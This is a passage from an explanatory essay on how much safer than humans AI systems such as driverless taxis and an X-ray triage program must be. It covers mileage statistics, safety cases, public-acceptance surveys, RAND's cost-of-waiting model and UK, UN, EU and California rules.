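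Showing a modest improvement takes many more miles. Over 275 million miles, human drivers would cause about 3.0 deaths and a car that was 20% safer about 2.4, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Over 5 billion miles, the expected numbers are about 54.5 and 43.6. A count of 43.6 typically varies by its square root, 6.6, and the gap of 10.9 is 1.65 times that, just enough for 95% confidence in a one-sided test.

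*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) gives the same 5 billion miles as RAND's figure for a 20% improvement, but criticises RAND and two companies for using the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. It proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. The table below uses the Poisson distribution, which also works for small counts, and the American death rate for 2024, 1.20 per 100 million miles:

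| Fatal events so far | Highest plausible average | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.20 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 250 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 395 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 525 million |
| 5 | 10.5 | 876 million |
| 10 | 17.0 | 1.41 billion |

### Why 271 million miles don't settle it

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are close to RAND's number, but that number assumes no deaths. People have died in at least two crashes involving Waymo's cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo taxi. The crash killed someone in another vehicle. In Tempe that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, and another vehicle then hit and killed the rider. With two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, the highest plausible rate is 6.3/2.713, or about 2.3 per 100 million miles, nearly twice the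 national death rate.

The Waymo cars don't appear to have caused either death. But the national rate for human drivers also includes crashes in which the driver did nothing wrong, so an analyst who excludes such crashes for Waymo must exclude them for humans too.

The national rate is also the wrong benchmark. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues object that RAND counted deaths, whereas a fleet's record counts its own vehicles in fatal crashes. Suppose 100 fatal crashes kill 110 people and involve 155 vehicles. Counted by vehicle, the human rate is then 155/110 times the death rate, or about 1.7 per 100 million miles, and a fleet would need only about 177 million miles without a fatal crash. But the requirement could also be higher, because Waymo's cars mostly drive on city streets, while the national rate includes rural highways, where people drive much faster. If the human rate on Waymo's streets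 were only 0.6 per 100 million miles, the fleet would need 500 million miles.

Finally, no single version of the software drove all those miles. Waymo's taxis covered about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. Even if one version had driven all 50 million without a fatal crash, its true rate of fatal crashes could plausibly be as high as 6 per 100 million miles, five times the national figure. At that pace, Waymo would have to leave its software unchanged for 15 months to reach 250 million miles.

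The best evidence on deaths is therefore indirect. Waymo's cars have far fewer crashes that cause serious injury or death, and many of the dangers that kill people, such as speeding and drunk driving, also injure them, so deaths have very likely fallen too. But the RAVE checklist cautions that minor and severe crashes have partly different causes, so a 95% reduction in serious crashes doesn't imply a 95% reduction in deaths.

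### Compare whole workflows, and repeat

A machine in use has people who help it, check it or take over from it. A fair comparison is between the old and new arrangements, including all the staff in each. If a company tests driverless taxis with one remote assistant for every ten cars and then moves to one for every fifty, it has changed the system even though the software is the same. The evaluator should also measure how long each car waits for an answer and record what it does in the meantime.

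*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) suggests diagramming every exchange of information between a person and a machine and asking how each could fail. In an invented example, a program recommends a new landing order to an air traffic controller when an aircraft makes an unplanned request to land. The recommendation may be accurate but keep shifting with tiny changes in the data, or take too long to understand. An accuracy score would reveal neither problem, yet either could lead a busy controller to ignore the program altogether or follow it blindly. The method finds possible failures but doesn't estimate how often they happen, so someone still has to test the person and machine together under realistic pressure.

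Any change to the software or the domain makes part of the old evidence out of date. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compare several ways of choosing which miles to count. Counting only one version's miles is precise, but that version may be replaced before it has driven far enough to be judged. Counting all miles provides more data, but is slow to show that the current software has become worse. A rolling window, such as the latest 50 million miles, is a compromise. There is no agreed rule for how big a change must be to count as a new version. A reasonable practice is to rerun a fixed set of difficult cases after every change and watch a rolling window in use. When the company adds something like freeways, it is reasonable to start the count again and use a new human benchmark for the new roads.

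### What a safety case adds

Even a perfect comparison of averages would leave out dangers that haven't caused harm yet. Engineers deal with these in a safety case, which McDermid and colleagues define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

Their procedure has eight phases. Engineers define the setting, identify dangerous scenarios one by one, and describe how the system should stay safe in each, for instance by giving way to an ambulance. They turn these descriptions into requirements, design the system to meet them, examine what happens when parts fail, plan for operation outside the intended domain, and test the result. They return to earlier phases whenever the design changes.

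For freeway work zones, the main claim of a safety case might be that the car will not drive into a closed lane. That claim would need separate evidence that the car recognises signs, cones and police vehicles, that it gives a closure priority over other goals, and that it stops safely if unsure. A reviewer who found no tests of cones without signs would know what was missing before a car met such a closure, a warning that a crash rate can't provide. However, the company usually writes its own safety case, and the writers may overlook a danger or accept poor evidence. The case therefore needs an independent reviewer, and crash statistics are a good check on whether its claims were true.

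Phil Koopman, who led the writing of UL 4600, an American standard for safety cases, has a more basic objection to relying on averages. A driver who carelessly runs someone over can't excuse it by pointing to years of safe driving, and Koopman argues that a company shouldn't be able to excuse a car's negligent behaviour with a good average either. Lower total harm also doesn't help someone whom the car endangers in a situation that a careful person would have handled easily, and the people harmed may be different from the people saved.

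The usual reply is that people also die when a safer machine stays off the road. Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths a year in a city and driverless cars would cause 60, including 10 from a fault that no careful driver would share. Keeping the cars out until engineers fix the fault would mean 40 more deaths a year.

That is a strong argument against a complete ban but a weak one for leaving the fault alone. If the fault matters on only 5% of miles, people could drive those miles while the machine drove the rest. If the other deaths were spread evenly across all miles, the total would be 50 × 0.95 + 100 × 0.05, or about 53, which is fewer than 60. Airbags show that a technology can save many lives overall and still need correcting. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues cite estimates that frontal airbags saved about 50,000 Americans between 1975 and 2017, and that airbags had killed 320 people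 by the start of 2009. Engineers redesigned them to protect people who sat too close or in the wrong position.

### An invented example: X-rays at night

Imagine a hospital where junior doctors read X-rays of injured arms and legs at night, and a radiologist checks them the next morning. The hospital is considering a program that would clear normal X-rays so those patients could go home sooner. A doctor would still look at every X-ray the program flagged. The numbers in this example are made up.

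The decision concerns adults at this hospital at night, so the benchmark is the verdicts its junior doctors gave on duty. Radiologists are not the benchmark because none work at night. The hospital runs the program on 3,000 consecutive patients over six months without showing doctors the results. Two radiologists who don't know the program's or the doctors' verdicts determine who had a fracture, and staff also check whether patients came back within a month. When the program rejects an image, the hospital counts the doctor's verdict instead, because a doctor would read that image in practice.

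The program misses 42 of 600 fractures and the doctors miss 60. It raises 240 false alarms, against 120 for the doctors. The hospital's doctors and a group of former patients agree that missing a fracture is about as bad as 10 false alarms. By that measure, the program's errors are as bad as 660 false alarms and the doctors' are as bad as 720, so the program seems slightly better.

But the groups are not alike. A fracture of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist, can cause lasting damage if nobody treats it, so the hospital gives each of those misses 50 points. It then separates patients with pain at the base of the thumb from the rest:

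| | Doctors | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected scaphoid injury: fractures missed, of 60 | 12 | 21 |
| Suspected scaphoid injury: false alarms | 20 | 30 |
| Other injuries: fractures missed, of 540 | 48 | 21 |
| Other injuries: false alarms | 100 | 210 |
| Total harm, in points | 1,200 | 1,500 |

The program now looks worse overall. The best arrangement is to leave suspected scaphoid injuries to the doctors, which adds 620 penalty points, and give the program the others, which adds 420. The total of 1,040 is 13% below the doctors' score.

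The hospital then checks whether chance could explain these differences. Among the other injuries, the program caught 36 fractures that the doctors missed and missed 9 that they caught, a difference that chance would almost never produce. Among the scaphoid fractures, it caught 4 that the doctors missed and missed 13 that they caught. Chance would produce a split that uneven about 5% of the time, so the evidence that the doctors are better there is weaker, but it gives the hospital no reason to take those patients away from the doctors.

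The silent test can't show what doctors will do with the program's flags, so the hospital tries the full arrangement for another six months, with radiologists still checking every image in the morning. Among a similar number of other injuries, the doctors dismiss 150 of the 210 false alarms but also 16 real fractures. That leaves 37 misses and 60 false alarms, or 430 points. With the doctors' review, the result is slightly worse than with the program's verdicts alone, but still much better than the 580 points for doctors without the program. The review spares 150 patients an unnecessary plaster cast, so the hospital may reasonably keep it.

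An injury can cut off the blood supply to a hand or foot, and a patient sent home with it could lose the limb. No such case appeared among the 3,000 patients in the silent test, but the rate could still be one in 1,000, or about six a year at this hospital. Ruling that out with more accuracy testing would take years. The hospital instead adds a rule that a doctor must see anyone with a cold, pale or numb hand or foot before discharge, whatever the program's result, and regularly checks that staff follow it.

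The morning check continues after the trial because it is the only way to notice missed fractures quickly. The program is expected to miss about 3.5 fractures a month among the other injuries. If it misses nine or more, which would happen by chance in only about one month in a hundred, doctors go back to reading everything until the hospital finds the reason. The hospital also reruns the program on the stored images after each software update, and repeats the silent test if it buys a new X-ray machine or wants to include children.

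## How much better than a human is enough

In the X-ray example, the program with doctors checking its flags did about a quarter less harm than doctors alone, and the hospital kept it. Another hospital could reject it based on the same numbers, because there is no general rule for how large an advantage has to be. Most of the debate about such a rule concerns self-driving cars, and proposals range from slightly safer than the average driver to about a hundred times safer.

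### The competing thresholds

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued for allowing self-driving cars once they are moderately safer than the average driver, and modelled a threshold of 10%. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, takes a similar view. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that she called the technology "not perfection" but safer than human drivers. She also said she believed society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if companies were open about safety.

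British law and a new United Nations regulation refer to a careful and competent driver, which is a stricter test than the average driver. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the NTSB, also wants self-driving cars "held to a higher standard", as CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reports, though he gave no figure. Members of the public have asked for cars several times safer than human-driven ones.

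California regulators ask whether a car poses an "unreasonable risk", without comparing it to a human driver. ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics, defines such a risk as one society would judge unacceptable in the context. In practice, a regulator has to make that judgment.

The thresholds are easier to compare using the invented crash rates from the discussion of human benchmarks, 4.0 per million miles for the average driver and 2.5 for a careful one:

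| Threshold | Highest crash rate allowed, per million miles |
|---|---|
| 10% safer than the average driver | 3.6 |
| As safe as a careful driver | 2.5 |
| Four to five times as safe as the average driver | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| A hundred times as safe as the average driver | 0.04 |
| No unreasonable risk | No fixed figure |

A car with 3.0 crashes per million miles would meet Kalra and Groves's standard but fail the British test. Even at 0.5 crashes per million miles, a car could fail California's test if it kept driving into closed lanes.

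### What people say they would accept

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, with some judging human-driven cars and others self-driving ones. The researchers calculated that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars to be equally acceptable. Half of the respondents hoped for about a hundredth of the risk of current traffic.

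Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injury crashes makes its cars between five and six times as safe as local drivers by that measure. They would pass the four-to-five-times test on the surface streets where Waymo made the comparison, but they fall far short of a hundredfold improvement.

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three American studies, with 4,566 participants, on the reasons behind such demands. In one study, about half of the 1,745 participants said how much safer than the average human driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. The rest answered the same question about a human ride-hailing driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that avoided 10% of the average driver's accidents.

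Respondents also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%, and people who rated their own driving more highly wanted the car to be safer. That is partly reasonable, because in the invented figures, a careful driver who switched to a car 10% safer than the average driver would go from 2.5 crashes per million miles to 3.6, an increase of 44%.

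Most people could be right to call themselves safer than average, because a few very bad drivers can raise the average crash rate. A ranking avoids this problem, and Shariff and colleagues got similar answers when they asked another 896 people where they ranked among American drivers. The median answer was the 76th percentile, although only half of all drivers can be above the 50th. The safety thresholds from this second survey are harder to interpret, because respondents read about safety as a percentage reduction in risk but had to answer with a percentile, and some may have confused the two.

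Overconfidence doesn't fully explain the high demands. In an experiment with 1,925 online workers, Shariff and colleagues told half of them that most people overrate themselves. This lowered the average self-ranking from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st, and people then demanded less of a human driver. Their demands of a self-driving car didn't change significantly. Across the whole experiment, participants on average wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%.

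Questions in general polls are vaguer, but the answers show how opinion changes over time. The American Automobile Association (AAA) surveyed about 1,000 American adults in January 2025. Only 13% of drivers said they would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, up from 9% a year earlier, and about six in ten were afraid to. In earlier AAA polls cited by Shariff and colleagues, the share who were afraid rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, the month after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. By 2025, the share had only fallen back to about its level before that crash.

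### Losing faith after a mistake

People may also reject a machine because they have seen it fail. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published five experiments on what they called algorithm aversion. In some, participants predicted from business-school students' applications how well the students would do, and in others, participants ranked American states by number of air passengers.

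Participants chose whether their pay would depend on an algorithm's future forecasts or a person's. Beforehand, some saw the algorithm's forecasts and how accurate they were, while others saw human forecasts, both kinds or neither. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. Dietvorst and his co-authors concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

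Outside the laboratory, losing confidence after one failure can make sense, because cars with the same software share its faults. That reason doesn't justify the choice of the participants who gave up money by rejecting an algorithm they had seen do better overall.

The same researchers later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A passenger in a driverless taxi has no such control. Shariff and colleagues cite a review that found people trust algorithms less when they feel less control over them. This may help explain the stricter demands on self-driving cars.

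Algorithm aversion can coexist with automation bias, in which people trust machines too much. The clinicians in the Kenyan trial ignored sound advice, while the radiologists in the mammogram experiment followed wrong suggestions. So people who say in a survey that they distrust a system they have never used may still rely on it too much after a month of use. Shariff and colleagues mention anecdotes of this change in passengers of self-driving cars.

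Stated preferences are also a weak guide to behaviour. Someone who tells a pollster she is afraid of driverless taxis may take one when it is raining and the fare is low. Waymo's half a million trips a week show that many people ride, but those passengers chose to ride and may care more about price or privacy than safety. Neither surveys about riding nor taxi bookings show how much risk pedestrians accept. Surveys also can't show how much safety a regulator should demand, since a person who refuses a slightly safer car may be choosing the greater danger.

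### The cost of waiting

In RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, Kalra and Groves tried to estimate how many more people would die under a strict safety threshold. Their model compared 500 scenarios with different assumptions about when self-driving cars arrive, how fast people adopt them and how fast the cars improve. One policy allowed the cars when they were 10% safer than the average American driver, and the others waited until they were 75% or 90% safer.

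Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports that the 10% policy could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. The policy saved more lives in nearly all short-term scenarios and in all long-term ones.

Most of the long-term gain can come from assuming that an early start brings very safe cars sooner, because developers use data from cars on public roads to improve them. In a much simpler version with invented numbers, human drivers cause 100 deaths a year in a region, and self-driving cars take over half the miles as soon as the law allows them. With an early start, the cars are 10% safer than human drivers for ten years and 90% safer after that. Otherwise, they stay off the roads until they are 90% safer.

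| Policy | Lives saved over 30 years |
|---|---|
| Start early | (5 × 10) + (45 × 20) = 950 |
| Wait, and reach 90% after 15 years | 45 × 15 = 675 |
| Wait, and reach 90% after 10 years | 45 × 20 = 900 |
| Start early, but early crashes limit the cars to a third of the miles | (3.3 × 10) + (30 × 20) = about 633 |

The early start saves 275 more lives than a 15-year wait, but only 50 of those are saved during the years when the cars are barely safer than people. The other 225 are saved because much safer cars arrive five years sooner. If developers could learn as quickly from simulation and supervised test drives, the early start would save only 50 more lives than waiting.

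The last row shows how the argument for an early start can fail. Shariff and colleagues warn that crashes during an early rollout could make people reluctant to adopt self-driving cars. That reluctance would be hard to overcome and would prolong the era of more dangerous human driving. Kalra and Groves found no long-term scenario in which waiting saved more lives, but their finding covers only the conditions they explored. It is uncertain how strong such a backlash would be. Fear rose after the Uber crash, yet Waymo later built a large taxi service.

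Deploying self-driving cars early can also change who dies. Suppose they reduce deaths from 100 to 90, but 30 of those 90 people would have survived with human drivers. The cars would have saved 40 people and killed 30 others, some of them pedestrians who never agreed to the trial. Koopman's objection to relying on averages applies here too.

Many people seem to give such new harms extra weight. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants chose between a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working and one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. Participants preferred the first, although its total risk was almost twice as high. If the harms are equally serious, choosing the first leads to more deaths. But if regulators dismiss this preference as a mistake, people may refuse the safer vaccine, and they may refuse self-driving cars for the same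 reason.

A 10% threshold would also be hard to enforce, because proving a 10% reduction in deaths would take billions of miles of driving. The argument is now less relevant to Waymo's surface-street service, which reports a reduction in injury crashes far greater than 10%. It still matters for newer companies and for roads where nobody has shown an advantage.

### What the law requires

Laws can require a machine to perform at least as well as a person, limit where and how people use it, or do both.

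| Law | Comparison with humans | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act and draft principles | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers | The car operates only within its design limits, and road safety improves overall |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | At least as safe as a competent and careful driver | The system poses no unreasonable risk |
| EU AI Act | None | The developer assesses the intended use and foreseeable misuse |
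| California's 2026 rules | None in the approval test | The car poses no unreasonable risk and stays within approved conditions |

The UK act received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads safer than they would be without those cars. "Careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for judging human drivers, as the UK Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains.

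The UK Department for Transport published the draft principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026) in June, and the consultation closed on 9 September. Britain's law commissions had earlier considered two other standards: a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and an overall record better than the average driver's. When an earlier government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents to its consultation supported it and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet this one.

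The department rejected a higher standard because nobody had defined or measured one, and because exceeding the international rules could delay the cars and their benefits. It also declined to set a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions. Britain has no large self-driving fleet to supply the data, and local police records are too unreliable for some comparisons. These are good reasons not to rely on a number before approval, but the chosen standard is still not easy to apply.

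People in six public workshops gave the standard moderate support, and more readily accepted it once they understood that it required better driving than the average driver's. They also found its wording ambiguous. The Dutch vehicle authority, for instance, is considering a definition based on drivers good enough to enter training as driving examiners, which a car could fail to meet even if it matched an ordinary sober driver.

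The draft deals with the ambiguity by listing behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The department believes that cars that behave this way will together be as safe as careful and competent drivers. This is a prediction, and Waymo's school-bus failures show how a car that usually behaves well can have a serious fault in one situation. The act requires the government to monitor the fleet and report on it every year, which would help test the prediction.

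Other draft principles address misapplication more directly. A car should recognise the limits of its design and have a way to respond when it may exceed them. Any comparison with people should use sober, attentive, law-abiding British drivers in similar places. The car should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group, which partly answers the worry about new victims. The principles do not cover the danger of handing control back to a person, which the department leaves to other parts of the rules.

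The UN regulation combines both kinds of test. A manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk, and the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must also have audited safety management and keep monitoring performance after the vehicles go into use (UN News, 2026). The regulation covers vehicles from cars to buses and lorries (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A forum of the UN's Economic Commission for Europe adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), and the British department had expected it to take effect in early 2027. It does not bind the United States, which is not a party to the agreement under which countries apply such regulations.

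The EU AI Act does not require an AI system to outperform people. The developer of a high-risk system must state its intended purpose and conditions of use, and assess the risks of that use. The developer must also assess foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour. For example, a company that sells a program for prioritising adult emergency patients should consider whether busy staff will use it for children. The organisation that uses the program must follow the instructions. The act also requires developers to design for human oversight and make overseers aware of automation bias.

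These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists as high-risk, including emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts. Cars mostly fall outside these duties because the EU regulates them through its vehicle-safety laws.

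California's rules rely most heavily on limits. The state adopted them on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* replaces an earlier requirement that cars be "safe to operate on public roads" with the test of unreasonable risk. A company must declare its operational design domain and certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside it. The company must also name conditions the cars can't handle reliably, such as snow or construction zones. It needs new approval to add a type of road or raise the top speed by more than 15 mph.

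A company must complete at least 50,000 driverless test miles before applying to carry the public in driverless cars. That is far too few to compare the cars' safety with that of human drivers. Human drivers would have about 0.19 injury crashes over that distance, based on Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 per million miles. A car with no injury crashes in 50,000 miles could still plausibly have a true rate of 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate. Approval therefore depends mainly on the company's safety case and its other test data.

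The DMV can also restrict part of an operation without suspending the whole permit. It can reduce the fleet, exclude certain types of road or weather, shorten operating hours, or require a test driver in the car. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can act immediately, as it did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

Partial restrictions reduce the harm from waiting that Kalra and Groves calculated. Their model compared dates for allowing self-driving cars in general, but a state can allow them on surface streets while engineers fix their behaviour on freeways. The company submits data on how it has dealt with the problem, and the DMV lifts the restriction once it is satisfied, but the rules set no maximum failure rate.
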